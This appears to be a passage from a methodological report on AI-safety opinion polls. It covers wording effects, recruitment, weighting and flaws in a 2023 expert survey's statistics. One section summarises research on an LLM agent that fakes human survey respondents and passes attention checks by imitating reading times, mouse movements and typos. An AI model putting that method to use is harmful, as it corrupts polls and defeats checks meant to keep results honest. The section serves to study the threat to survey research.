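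YouGov found a smaller effect in a British experiment on a better-known subject, the war in Ukraine. It randomly assigned respondents to one of three questions about whether the government was doing enough to help Ukrainians. When asked whether they agreed that the government was not doing enough, 22% agreed. Adding the words "or disagree" made no real difference, with 24% agreeing. When the choices were "too little", "too much" and "about the right amount", only 17% chose "too little".

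The balanced phrase "agree or disagree", which AIPI also used, therefore seems to offer little protection against acquiescence. But acquiescence may not explain the whole drop to 17%, because the third version also offered a comfortable middle answer that the other two lacked.

### What the alternative does to the answer

A forced choice avoids the bias towards agreeing because neither answer consists of agreeing, and Pew recommends it over agree/disagree statements for that reason. However, the result depends heavily on the alternative offered. In January 2002, Pew asked half of a sample whether domestic policy or foreign policy deserved more of President Bush's attention, and 52% chose domestic policy. For the other half, Pew kept the domestic option but replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", and the share choosing domestic policy fell to 33%.

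Two sets of paired comparisons in AIPI's survey show the same thing. In one, respondents compared three approaches to AI two at a time: no regulation, mandatory safety standards (AIPI called them "regulatory guardrails"), and a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than today's until research proves they would be safe. In the other, they compared three ways of treating new data centers in their own community.

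| Choice | Result | "Not sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 14% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 19% |
| Mandatory standards or temporary ban | 66% to 21% | 13% |
| No local data centers, or data centers without AI rules | 57% to 21% | 22% |
| Data centers with AI rules, or without | 73% to 6% | 20% |
| Data centers with AI rules, or no local data centers | 47% to 38% | 15% |

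When the alternative was no regulation, 63% of voters chose to ban more powerful AI, but only 21% did when the alternative was standards. AIPI described the ban in almost identical words both times, so supporters and opponents of a ban could each truthfully report the figure that suited them. AIPI interprets the 63% as more a rejection of no regulation than a call for prohibition, which seems right. Together, the three pairings give a consistent ranking that no single percentage could show, with standards first, the ban second and no regulation last.

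The responses on the ban also show that agreement with a statement is limited evidence of which policy people prefer. The same respondents had agreed by 82% to 8% that companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over them. The statement differs from the ban, since a system can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than people, and the statement did not include making anything illegal. But many of the people who agreed with it must have preferred standards to a ban when offered both.

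Support for a local ban on data centers fell by 19 points when the survey added safety rules to the alternative option. The AI Policy Institute's press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), overstates this result as a change from majority opposition to "majority support". Respondents preferred the regulated data center to the ban by 47% to 38%, which is only a plurality, and someone who prefers it to a ban may still not want it. The rules were also part of a package that included worker retraining, so the 19-point fall cannot be attributed to safety rules alone.

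The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that 61% of US adults opposed a data center near their home, close to AIPI's 57%. The Annenberg survey began a few days after AIPI's ended and offered no rival plan. AIPI's unregulated option therefore seems to have produced about as much opposition as offering no alternative, and the regulated option seems to have reduced that opposition by roughly a third. That leaves 38% who would refuse a data center even with the rules, a group the press release mentions only briefly.

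The alternatives offered in each question may also explain some of the disagreement between AIPI and other pollsters. When AIPI asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared AI safety standards, 55% supported the idea and 26% opposed it. Fox News (2026), polling a month earlier, asked voters to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently, and they split 51% to 49%. Among Republicans, AIPI found more support than opposition (49% to 33%), while in the Fox poll six in ten preferred acting independently. Some people may find it easier to choose acting independently, which sounds like a policy in its own right, than to "oppose" safety standards. Almost nobody was undecided in the Fox poll, compared with 19% in AIPI's.

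### Testing the claim that support persists

AIPI supports its claim about framings with a chart of eight questions: the five forced choices and three support/oppose items from the first table. The oversight side leads on each by at least five to two. In its methodology section, AIPI says that it asked about several topics in multiple framings "using split-sample experiments".

The published files show no sign of such an experiment. The crosstabs list between 1,005 and 1,007 respondents for every policy item, so practically everyone answered all of them. The range from 59% to 78% therefore comes from the same people answering eight questions in one sitting.

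This weakens the claim because people who have just supported one form of safety review may want to appear consistent when they reach the next, or may have been persuaded by what they have read. The first oversight item already mentions cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. Earlier questions can change the answers to later ones. In 2008, 66% told Pew that Republican leaders should work with Barack Obama, but 81% said so when Pew had first asked whether Democratic leaders should work with Republicans. In AIPI's printed order, support for the three single proposals rises from 59% to 65% to 71%. The accumulating arguments could have caused that rise, but so could the differences between the proposals.

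Those differences are the other weakness, because the two figures are for different policies. The 59% is for testing by government experts, and the 71% is for a law requiring companies to do the testing. A test of framing would keep the policy the same and change only the wording, as YouGov did with its 2023 question on an AI pause.

The choice of eight questions also affects the result. International standards, supported by 55% to 26%, would have fallen below both the range and the five-to-two ratio. Leaving them out is defensible because the chart concerns federal oversight. AIPI's claim in a chart title that every oversight measure it tested "clears 65%" among Republicans is harder to defend, because 62% of them chose required review, 61% chose government-led standards and 49% supported international standards.

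AIPI also says it paired each option with its "strongest objection". But in the choices between standards, a ban and no regulation, respondents read no argument against standards. They read that standards would help prevent bioweapons, while for no regulation they read only that users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Elsewhere the objections were usually red tape, slower innovation and government control.

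The introduction to AIPI's report presents the skeptics' case better than the questionnaire does. It lists benefits that premature rules might sacrifice, including faster drug discovery, wider access to medical and legal expertise, and small businesses able to compete with large ones. The questions mention none of these. The item on international standards included the most pointed objection, that China would continue without restrictions while foreign governments gained influence over US companies, and it had the lowest support of the survey's eight support/oppose items.

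If the order of the answer options distorted the results, it probably worked against AIPI's conclusion. People who complete a survey themselves tend to favor options near the top of a list, according to Pew, and the winning option is printed second in all ten pairings on oversight, bans and data centers. AIPI doesn't say whether respondents saw the options in the printed order or whether it rotated them.

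### What the consistent direction is worth

The AI Policy Institute concedes on the web version of *The AI Safety Majority* that "the size of the oversight majority depends on the question". The evidence that a majority supports oversight is still fairly good, because the question formats have different faults. Acquiescence can inflate agreement with a statement, but it cannot easily explain why people pick the second of two described options. All eight results on federal oversight are also above 50%, so there would still be a majority even if every undecided respondent opposed it.

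The margins are large compared with most of the known effects. The narrowest lead among the eight questions is 36 points. YouGov's leading question on the European Convention on Human Rights raised net support for leaving by 25 points compared with its neutral question. A distortion of that size would reduce AIPI's narrowest lead to about 11 points.

Bold Decision's poll on SB 1047 is a counterexample, because an unflattering description of the bill drew more opposition than support. Eight questions from one organization can also share a slant. AIPI mentions that YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and found similar results. YouGov used identical wording, so the check provides some evidence about AIPI's panel but doesn't test whether the questions are slanted.

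Agreement between pollsters who write their own questions is better evidence. In the Annenberg survey, 68% of adults said that the government has done too little to regulate AI. The survey used a probability-based panel, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and did not give respondents a list of safety measures to approve. In the Fox poll, 77% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats gave priority to protecting the public interest. Both results are in the same direction as AIPI's. Neither shows whether 59% or 78% is closer to the truth, because people who answered "too little" could have wanted anything from a disclosure rule to a ban.

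## Recruiting the public: four American polls of autumn 2026

In September and October 2026, CBS News, Quinnipiac University, AP-NORC (a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC) and Navigator Research each published a national poll on AI. All four found that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly or under more rules. The pollsters wrote their own questions and recruited people in different ways, so the polls can help show whether recruitment affects the answers.

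### Who the four pollsters asked

Quinnipiac phones people at random. According to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Methodology*, a computer generates landline and cell phone numbers, and live interviewers try each unanswered number at least three times. AP-NORC invites members of AmeriSpeak, a panel that NORC built by contacting randomly chosen households. CBS News has polled for years through YouGov's opt-in panel. Navigator, a project aligned with the Democrats, usually surveys registered voters from opt-in online panels.

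| Poll | Published in 2026 | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News | 18 September | Adults, usually about 2,000, online opt-in | What should happen to AI development | Most want to slow it, not stop it |
| Quinnipiac | 30 September | Adults, usually over 1,000, random phone numbers | Requiring AI developers to "meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose |
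| AP-NORC | 8 October | 2,140 adults, random-household panel | Whether AI in the US is developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly, 27% about right |
| Navigator | 21 October | Registered voters, usually about 1,000, online opt-in | Whether they want more or less regulation of AI | 66% more, 12% less |

### Which results can be compared

AP-NORC's 64% and Navigator's 66% are close only by coincidence, since a person can think AI is moving too fast without wanting more regulation, or the reverse. Navigator's figure is also hard to compare with Quinnipiac's 86%. Whether respondents want "more regulation" depends on how much they think already exists, whereas Quinnipiac described a specific requirement and didn't say that the government would set the standards. That omission may matter a good deal, because in Navigator Research's *More Anxious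 than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 48% named independent experts among the three groups they most trusted to regulate AI, and only 33% named a new federal agency.

Three of the polls covered the pace of AI development. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. This fits the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Quinnipiac's two groups add up to 77%, which is 13 points above the share who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly. But AP-NORC asked people to judge the current pace, while Quinnipiac asked what companies should do and offered both slowing down and stopping as answers. The results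 point in the same direction, but because the questions differed, the 13-point gap can't be attributed to the use of phones or panels.

Two polls that both recruit at random are still not comparable if they offer different answers. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* reports that in late September 42% of registered voters thought the Democrats would handle AI better and 29% the Republicans, while 13% volunteered that there was no difference. In the same month, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) put the Democrats at 23% and the Republicans at 21%, with 39% saying that neither party could be trusted. The Democrats' lead was therefore 13 points in the first poll and two in the second. The difference between voters and all adults may explain some of this gap, but Quinnipiac's respondents had to think of "no difference" themselves,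 and many people who distrust both parties will name one if pressed.

"Not sure" options have a similar effect. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 31% of adults approved of how President Trump was handling AI and 67% disapproved. *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on web panels a week or so earlier, included the same kind of question with a "not sure" option, and 19% approved, 52% disapproved and 29% were not sure.

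Results from the different recruitment methods match most closely on a question about priorities. *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (Civita, 2026) reports Quinnipiac's finding that 81% considered safety more important than staying at the forefront of AI innovation, while 14% put innovation first. The likely voters in *Trump and AI* chose safety over innovation by 76% to 12%. Among people who chose a side, safety received 85% in the phone poll and 86% in the web poll. The two polls could agree by luck, and their wordings aren't identical, but if recruitment had a large effect on this question, something else must have offset it.

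Comparisons over time are safer when a pollster repeats its own question, because a constant bias then affects both results equally. Navigator's 66% was up six points from December 2025. With 1,000 people in each survey, chance alone could produce a change of about four points, or nearly six if weighting reduced precision as much as it did in AIPI's June survey. The increase is therefore probably real, but it barely exceeds the larger of these margins.

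### What random recruitment buys

Most people whom pollsters try to recruit, whether by phone or for a panel, don't take part. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) gives the figures for an earlier survey on the same panel. Of the households that NORC tried to recruit to the panel, 24.9% joined, and 29.7% of the members invited to the July survey completed it. Multiplying the two gives a cumulative response rate of 7.4%. Response rates for phone polls are no better; Pew's had fallen to 6% by 2018.

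A random sample missing more than nine in ten of the people selected is open to fair criticism, but the pollster still chose whom to approach. NORC knows which households refused and can compare their neighborhoods with those of households that joined. A retired farmer who would never look for paid surveys may still reply to a letter or open the door. An opt-in panel has no list of people who could have joined but did not, and people who never see its advertisement cannot take part. Quinnipiac University Poll also chooses whom to approach, and tells people who ask to take part in its polls that they cannot volunteer.

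The word "random" in a methods statement can mislead. Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) states that its 2,000 adults, reached by text message and through a panel, were all "randomly selected". If the panel was opt-in, picking its members at random gives a random sample only of volunteers. Some firms also mix methods. Verasight, for example, recruits by random addresses, random text messages and targeted online advertising.

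To measure how much difference recruitment makes, Pew gave the same questionnaire to three opt-in samples and three panels recruited from random addresses (*Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, 2023). It then compared the answers with 28 figures from government surveys and other high-quality sources, on matters such as smoking and receipt of benefits. The random-address panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8. The opt-in error was about 11 points for adults under 30 and for Hispanic adults.

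That is the best evidence for preferring AP-NORC's method, but Pew could check only facts about people's lives. A sample with too many smokers doesn't necessarily have too many supporters of regulation.

### Are online respondents too comfortable with AI?

People who fill in online surveys for small payments, perhaps several times a week, are probably more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education, and such people tend to view AI more favorably. AmeriSpeak reduces this bias by interviewing some members by phone, but only 53 of the 1,165 respondents in July were interviewed that way.

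Pollsters sometimes try to correct for the absence of people who are not online. Harvard Harris Poll (2025), which recruits from opt-in web panels, adds propensity score weighting to ordinary weights for characteristics such as age, income and education. The pollster estimates how likely a person with certain characteristics is to be online, then gives more weight to respondents who resemble people who are not. The correction works only if those respondents also share the opinions of the people they stand in for, and a 75-year-old who takes web surveys may not share the views of one who has never owned a computer.

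Navigator's results give a rough idea of how much an excess of frequent AI users could skew a poll. Among frequent users, 26% felt more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 58% of people who seldom or never used it. A sample with ten percentage points too many frequent users and ten too few people who seldom or never used AI would understate the anxious share by about three points and overstate the hopeful share by nearly as much.

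Support for regulation would move much less, because 62% of frequent users wanted more of it, close to the overall 66%. If frequent users made up half of Navigator's sample, support among the other half would be 70%, and ten points too many frequent users would lower the total by less than one point. If online panels do overrepresent frequent users, they probably understate support for regulation slightly, whereas critics of pro-regulation polls usually suspect that they overstate it.

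This calculation covers only differences between users and non-users, and direct evidence is scarce. None of the four polls ran the obvious test of putting identical AI questions to an opt-in panel and a random sample in the same week. Similar questions have produced similar answers, for example on safety and innovation, and on local data centers in the AIPI and Annenberg surveys of June. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) also found 89% support for independent review of the most powerful systems before release, close to Quinnipiac's 86% for independent standards.

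The polls' findings are least consistent on age. In AP-NORC's poll, people under 30 expressed more concern than those aged 60 or older, and Quinnipiac University Poll's earlier AI poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), found that Generation Z was the most pessimistic about jobs. Both polls recruited respondents at random. But in the AI Policy Institute's opt-in survey, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. Verasight, which recruits partly online, likewise found that support for disclosing safety tests was stronger among older people.

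The polls' different results for young adults could come from recruitment, since opt-in panels do worst with that age group, or from the questions. A 22-year-old may fear losing a first job to AI and think it is moving too fast, yet still find it exciting and have no strong feelings about disclosure rules. Nobody can tell which explanation is right until somebody puts AIPI's question to a random sample. Claims about what "young people" think of AI safety deserve more suspicion than claims about the whole population.

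### How weighting shrinks a sample

Weighting makes results noisier, because an estimate then depends more heavily on the people with large weights. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample that would be as precise as the weighted one. If *w* is the weight of each respondent, a standard approximation is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} \qquad\qquad \text{design effect} = \frac{n}{n_{\text{eff}}}$$

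In the earlier example, graduates made up half of the sample but 35% of the population, so each graduate counted as 0.7 of a person and each non-graduate as 1.3. With 1,000 respondents, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 1,090. The effective sample size is 1,000² / 1,090, or about 917, and the design effect is 1.09. Correcting this one imbalance therefore reduces precision as much as losing about 83 interviews would.

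AIPI had to correct much more. A simple random sample of 1,007 has a margin of error of 3.1 points, but AIPI reported 4.2 for its June survey. Because the margin depends on the square root of the sample size, the design effect is the square of the ratio between the two margins:

$$\left(\frac{4.2}{3.09}\right)^2 \approx 1.85 \qquad\qquad \frac{1{,}007}{1.85} \approx 545$$

The 1,007 voters gave AIPI about as much precision as 545 randomly chosen voters would have. Weighting would reduce precision this much if, for example, half the respondents counted as 1.9 people each and the other half as less than a tenth of a person each. AIPI weighted on gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and also reduced the weight of people who failed attention checks, which must have made the weights more uneven.

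The same calculation works for any poll that reports its sample size and margin of error. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reports both for its May phone poll, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reports the design effect directly.

| Survey | Recruitment | People | Stated margin | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Opt-in | 1,007 | ±4.2 | 1.85 | 545 |
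| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Web panels | 1,007 | ±4.0 | 1.68 | 600 |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Random households | 2,140 | ±2.9 | 1.87 | 1,140 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, May 2026 | Random phone numbers | 1,316 | ±3.4 | 1.58 | 830 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026 | Mostly random panel | 1,320 | ±3.5 | 1.67 | 790 |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Mixed | 1,690 | ±2.8 | 1.38 | 1,225 |
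| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Text message and panel | 2,000 | ±2.2 | 1.00 | 2,000 |

AP-NORC's design effect is as large as AIPI's, even though its recruitment is much better. The Future of Life Institute weighted its data but reported the margin of error for a simple random sample, so its design effect works out to 1.00. With AP-NORC's design effect, its margin would have been about three points. Its poll would therefore rank first by stated margin only because that margin ignores weighting.

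Even the figure of 545 makes AIPI's poll look more reliable than it is, because the formula captures only the noise from unequal weights and leaves out any selection bias that weighting fails to remove. Suppose 65% of voters support safety reviews and, within every group defined by age, sex, race, education and past vote, supporters are 20% more likely than other voters to join a survey panel. Supporters will then make up 69% of the panel, both before and after weighting by those traits. That four-point error is about as large as AIPI's whole margin.

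### Careless respondents and invented ones

Some of the error in opt-in surveys comes from people who don't read the questions. In 2022, Pew asked an opt-in sample whether they had a license to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of respondents under 30 answered yes, though the true share is practically zero. Some people click through surveys for the money, and they tend to choose "yes" or "agree", perhaps because they think a "no" might disqualify them. Others lie about their age to get into a survey that needs young people, which is one reason results for the young are so inaccurate.

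Careless agreement distorts small percentages most. In December 2023, an opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew asked the same question of its panel, which is recruited from random addresses, and found 3%. The error is much smaller for a popular statement. If one respondent in twenty agrees with everything, a poll will show 71.5% support when the true figure is 70%. Careless agreement alone therefore can't have created the large majorities for AI safety measures, though it could badly distort estimates of a rare view, such as support for banning AI altogether.

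Software that answers like a careful human is a harder problem. The political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that answers surveys as a person with a given age, education, income and politics, and described it in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (PNAS, 2025). The agent also imitated human reading times and mouse movements and typed with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Each completed survey cost about five cents, while a human might be paid $1.50 for one, so a fraudster could profit from running many agents at once.

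Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses would have been enough to change who was ahead in each of seven national polls before the 2024 election. Those races were nearly tied, whereas AIPI found 65% in favor of formal safety reviews and 19% against. It would take about 460 fake opponents, added to AIPI's 1,007 respondents, to erase that lead. Fifty would lower support by about three points. It would be much easier for a campaign group or company to make a close question look settled than to erase a lead that large.

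AIPI's attention checks would offer little protection against an agent like this. Panel companies can also verify a member's identity and payment details, look for several accounts on one device, and limit how many surveys each person takes. Westwood showed what an agent could do inside a questionnaire, but did not measure how many agents are already in commercial panels. Identity checks stop only invented people, though. A real, verified member can still give the questionnaire to a chatbot and collect the payment, and in a survey about AI, the chatbot would then be answering questions about products like itself.

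Random recruitment limits this abuse but doesn't prevent it. Most AmeriSpeak members answer on the web and could use an agent too, but NORC invited each household itself, so nobody can join repeatedly. Quinnipiac's live phone calls are even harder to exploit. Software can hold a phone conversation, but a fraudster would have to wait for Quinnipiac to dial a number they controlled.

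## A small invited sample: 51 specialists on what AI companies should do

In April 2023, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organization, asked 92 people what companies building advanced AI should do. They chose the people by hand because there was no register of AI experts to draw from. Fifty-one replied, and they agreed with nearly every statement in the survey. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) includes every statement, the count for every answer and the averages by sector, so outsiders can check much of the analysis. The answers are too old to show what specialists think now, but the survey is useful for studying what agreement in a small invited sample can mean.

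### How GovAI chose the 92

The researchers first chose sectors: AI companies, universities, civil society (nonprofits and think tanks) and others, including government and consulting. They then chose organizations within each sector and people within each organization, and added some people from outside those organizations. They judged expertise mainly by publications and positions, but also considered who would be available and willing to take part.

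The sample is purposive, so its quality depends on the researchers' judgment. Schuett and colleagues concede that they probably favored experts they already knew. One of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named worked at GovAI itself.

Twenty-five of the 51 respondents worked at AI companies. The paper's table gives this as 43.9% because it divides by the 57 sector selections respondents made rather than by the 51 people. Of the 12 company employees on the public list, 11 worked at Google DeepMind. The other company respondents may have been more varied, but the AI company group could still consist largely of Google DeepMind employees.

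During the survey period, GovAI also invited the same 92 people to a one-hour online workshop on creating and implementing safety practices. Twenty-one attended, and the hosts reminded them to fill in the questionnaire. GovAI sent more emails in the last three days, partly in case spam filters had caught the earlier ones. These efforts probably helped raise the response rate to 55%, compared with 17% in Zhang and colleagues' survey of machine-learning researchers. But discussing how to implement safety practices may also have made attendees who answered afterwards readier to endorse those on the list. Comparing answers from before and after the workshop would be a simple check.

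Nonresponse is a smaller problem here than in most surveys. Fifty of the 51 respondents agreed that companies should commission outside audits of their models before release. Even if all 41 people who did not reply had disagreed, 54% of those invited would still have been in favor. There is more uncertainty about the views of people GovAI did not invite.

### Fifty statements and 103 disagreements

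Respondents rated 50 statements that began "AGI labs should" or a close variant. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. "AGI labs" meant companies trying to build it, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Microsoft and Meta. Thirty statements were compulsory and 20 were optional. Answers ranged from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (+2), with a separate "I don't know" option.

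On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each statement, and a majority agreed with every statement except one. Seven measures reached 98% agreement, which in a sample of this size means everyone but one person. These measures included risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits and red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave. Of the 2,285 answers respondents gave, only 103 (4.5%) were disagreements.

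| AI companies should… | Agree | Strongly agree | Disagree | Don't know | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before release | 98.0% | 92.2% | 0% | 0% | 51 |
| Commission outside model audits | 98.0% | 84.3% | 2.0% | 0% | 51 |
| Pause if a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 92.2% | 74.5% | 3.9% | 0% | 51 |
| Avoid creating hype | 86.3% | 33.3% | 2.0% | 0% | 51 |
| Not open-source powerful models unless shown to be safe | 84.3% | 56.9% | 13.7% | 0% | 51 |
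| Let other labs' researchers scrutinize models | 59.0% | 17.9% | 15.4% | 17.9% | 39 |
| Adopt enterprise risk management | 56.9% | 27.5% | 5.9% | 25.5% | 51 |
| Not release models far more capable than existing ones | 56.8% | 21.6% | 16.2% | 10.8% | 37 |
| Notify other labs before release | 42.1% | 10.5% | 13.2% | 15.8% | 38 |

### What near-uniform agreement can mean

The specialists may simply have agreed. Testing a powerful model before selling it is not a radical idea. Nearly half of the respondents worked for the companies that would have to do the testing, and an endorsement of rules is more persuasive when it comes from people whose own employer would have to follow them. But the answers were anonymous and did not commit any company to anything.

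Much of the agreement may also come from vague wording. One statement was that labs should establish "appropriate safety restrictions", and respondents were unlikely to reject restrictions already described as appropriate. Others called for "adequate measures" against espionage, or for a pause in development when capabilities are "sufficiently dangerous". Two people could both strongly agree with the pause even if one would have stopped work on the models of 2023 and the other would accept almost any capability short of producing a working bioweapon. Schuett and colleagues also didn't specify any timing, so some respondents may have been thinking of the coming year and others of the period just before AGI.

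Agreeing with a statement always meant favoring more caution. As with the AI Policy Institute's three statements, this makes it impossible to separate real support from acquiescence bias. Specialists probably agree less automatically than the general public, but they also answered quickly, taking a median of 11 minutes for the whole questionnaire, or about 15 seconds per statement.

The way GovAI chose respondents also made agreement more likely. It looked for a track record in AGI safety and governance, and few people build one if they think that the risks are imaginary or that companies need no special rules. Similarly, fire-safety engineers would agree that buildings need smoke detectors. They would probably be right, and their opinion would deserve more weight than a passer-by's, but we could infer little from their agreement about what architects or landlords thought.

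The survey doesn't show how much each cause contributed. To find out, GovAI could have given a random half of the respondents a more specific version of each statement, or included a few statements that a cautious respondent would disagree with. But with only 51 people, such an experiment would have detected only very large effects.

### Where the specialists still differed

The share who *strongly* agreed varied far more between measures than the share who agreed at all. Outside audits and avoiding hype were 12 points apart on total agreement but 51 points apart on strong agreement. Strong agreement is therefore more useful to a policymaker choosing between measures, although some respondents may choose the end of a scale more readily than others.

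A quarter of the respondents said they didn't know whether labs should adopt enterprise risk management, in which a company manages all its risks under one framework. This is some evidence that respondents weren't ticking "agree" without reading. Of the 38 who gave a view, 76% agreed, so the statement ranks low on total agreement largely because many respondents did not recognize the idea. The result also shows a limit to the sample's expertise, because risk managers in banking or aviation would know the term well. Schuett and colleagues say they should have described the idea more accessibly, and they recommend including people from other safety-critical industries in future surveys.

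Seven of the 50 statements account for 41 of the 103 disagreements. Four of the seven would have companies tell a government or rival labs their plans, or open their models to rivals' researchers. Another is the rule against releasing a model much more capable than any existing one, which would stop a company from taking a large lead over its competitors. Agreement seems to fall when a statement makes clear what a company would have to give up, but these statements differ in other ways too. Four of the five statements with the lowest average ratings were optional, and 12 to 15 people skipped each of those four.

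Low agreement also took two forms. On open-sourcing, seven people disagreed, one was neutral and nobody chose "don't know", which looks like a real dispute. On notifying other labs, 45% were neutral or did not know, so many of them may never have considered the idea.

### Did company staff agree more than academics?

In *New Survey*, a blog summary of the results, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues say that the experts "closest to the technology" appeared to agree most. The paper reports average ratings of 1.54 for company staff, 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics, and describes the gaps between company staff and the other two groups as highly significant (*p* < 0.001). A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ.

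The test was a Mann–Whitney U test. It pairs every member of one group with every member of the other and counts how often the first has the higher score, with ties counting as half. With 25 company employees and 13 academics, the largest possible result is

$$U_{\max} = 25 \times 13 = 325$$

The paper reports a U of 325,295. The analysts probably compared individual ratings. Twenty-five people rating up to 50 statements produce up to 1,250 ratings and 13 people produce up to 650, which raises the maximum U to 812,500. A misplaced decimal point cannot explain the figure, because 325.295 would still exceed the maximum of 325 for groups of 25 and 13 people, and U takes only whole and half values.

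The problem is that 50 ratings from one person aren't 50 independent pieces of evidence. An academic who dislikes strong language may choose "somewhat agree" throughout, and the test then counts that single habit dozens of times. Statisticians estimate the damage with a design effect like the one for weighting. If each person gives *m* ratings and *c* is the correlation between two ratings by the same person, then

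$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\,c$$

The average respondent gave 45 ratings. If the correlation between ratings from the same person were 0.2 (an assumed figure), the design effect would be 9.8, and the 585 or so ratings from 13 academics would carry about as much information as 60 independent ones. The true standard error would be about three times the one used in the test. A *p*-value of 0.001 would then become about 0.3, which is not evidence of a difference.

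A better test would first average each person's ratings, leaving 25 averages to compare with 13. If the groups did not differ, U would have a mean of about 162 and a standard deviation of about 32. To pass the usual 5% threshold, U would have to exceed roughly 226, which means the company employee was more favorable in about 70% of pairs. The averages should cover only the 30 compulsory statements, because the optional ones were less popular and skipping them would inflate a person's average.

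Another option is a multilevel model, which keeps all the ratings but accounts for who gave them:

$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{company}_i + u_i + v_j + e_{ij}$$

Here *y* is person *i*'s rating of statement *j*, *u* is that person's general tendency to agree, *v* is the statement's popularity, and *e* is the remaining variation. The coefficient β₁ is the gap between company staff and the comparison group. In this model, its uncertainty depends mainly on the number of people, so 13 academics rating many statements provide less information about the gap than hundreds of academics would. Because ratings on the five-point scale cluster near the top, a version of the model for ordered categories would be safer. Either method would also need a rule for people who ticked two sectors and might belong to both groups.

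In the other comparison, between company staff and the 13 people from civil society, the paper reports a U of 1,106,715, which is above even the maximum possible if each rating is counted separately. That figure must come from larger groups than the paper describes, a different calculation or an error.

The averages are doubtful too, so it isn't clear that company staff agreed more than the other groups. An appendix table lists each sector's average rating of every statement, and the mean of those 50 averages is 1.42 for company staff, 1.45 for academics and 1.34 for civil society. On the 30 compulsory statements, academics averaged 1.61 and company staff 1.42, and academics were more favorable on 23. The appendix lists 11 academics and the text 13, which might explain some of the discrepancy in the academics' average. But both list 25 company employees, and weighting each statement by the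 number of these employees who answered it gives an average of 1.44, still well below the reported 1.54.

On some individual statements, company staff were less keen than academics, such as those on pausing when a model shows dangerous capabilities (1.36 against 1.91) and notifying a government before release (0.55 against 1.45). They were keener on letting researchers from other labs examine their models (1.22 against 0.33). Perhaps they preferred oversight by their peers to oversight by the state. But Schuett and colleagues found no significant differences between sectors when they tested each statement separately, using a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. Because the groups were so small, that result doesn't show that the sectors agreed, and Schuett and colleagues warn that such tests may miss real differences.

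### Is broad agreement on abstract practices useful?

Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, but call the high agreement "a feature, not a bug". They aimed to identify practices with broad support, which companies, standards bodies and legislators could then develop in detail. They say the "why", "how" and "when" remain open, and they did not ask respondents for their reasons.

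This is a fair defense of the survey as the start of a process. A standards committee could sensibly begin with model audits and leave notifying competitors for later. Respondents also suggested 50 further practices, including protection for whistleblowers and limits on model size, so the survey was useful for collecting ideas. The defense is weaker when the 98% is cited as support for a particular bill, because a bill has to specify who the auditor is, what the auditor may see and what happens when a model fails.

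In 2023, 47 of the 51 respondents agreed that labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. GovAI's statement did not mention competitors, so their agreement left open whether a lab should pause alone. Participants in GovAI's workshop did discuss competitors, and warned that a lab might accept lower profits for the sake of safety only if the others did the same. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approach danger thresholds, and that some made their pledges depend on what competitors do. These decisions don't show that the respondents were insincere, since most of them probably had no say in the matter.

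### Asking for priorities and feasibility

Several later expert surveys asked questions that made it harder for respondents to approve of everything. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) listed 105 technical research areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them; 53 took part. Respondents gave two separate ratings to each area they knew: whether solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses, and whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

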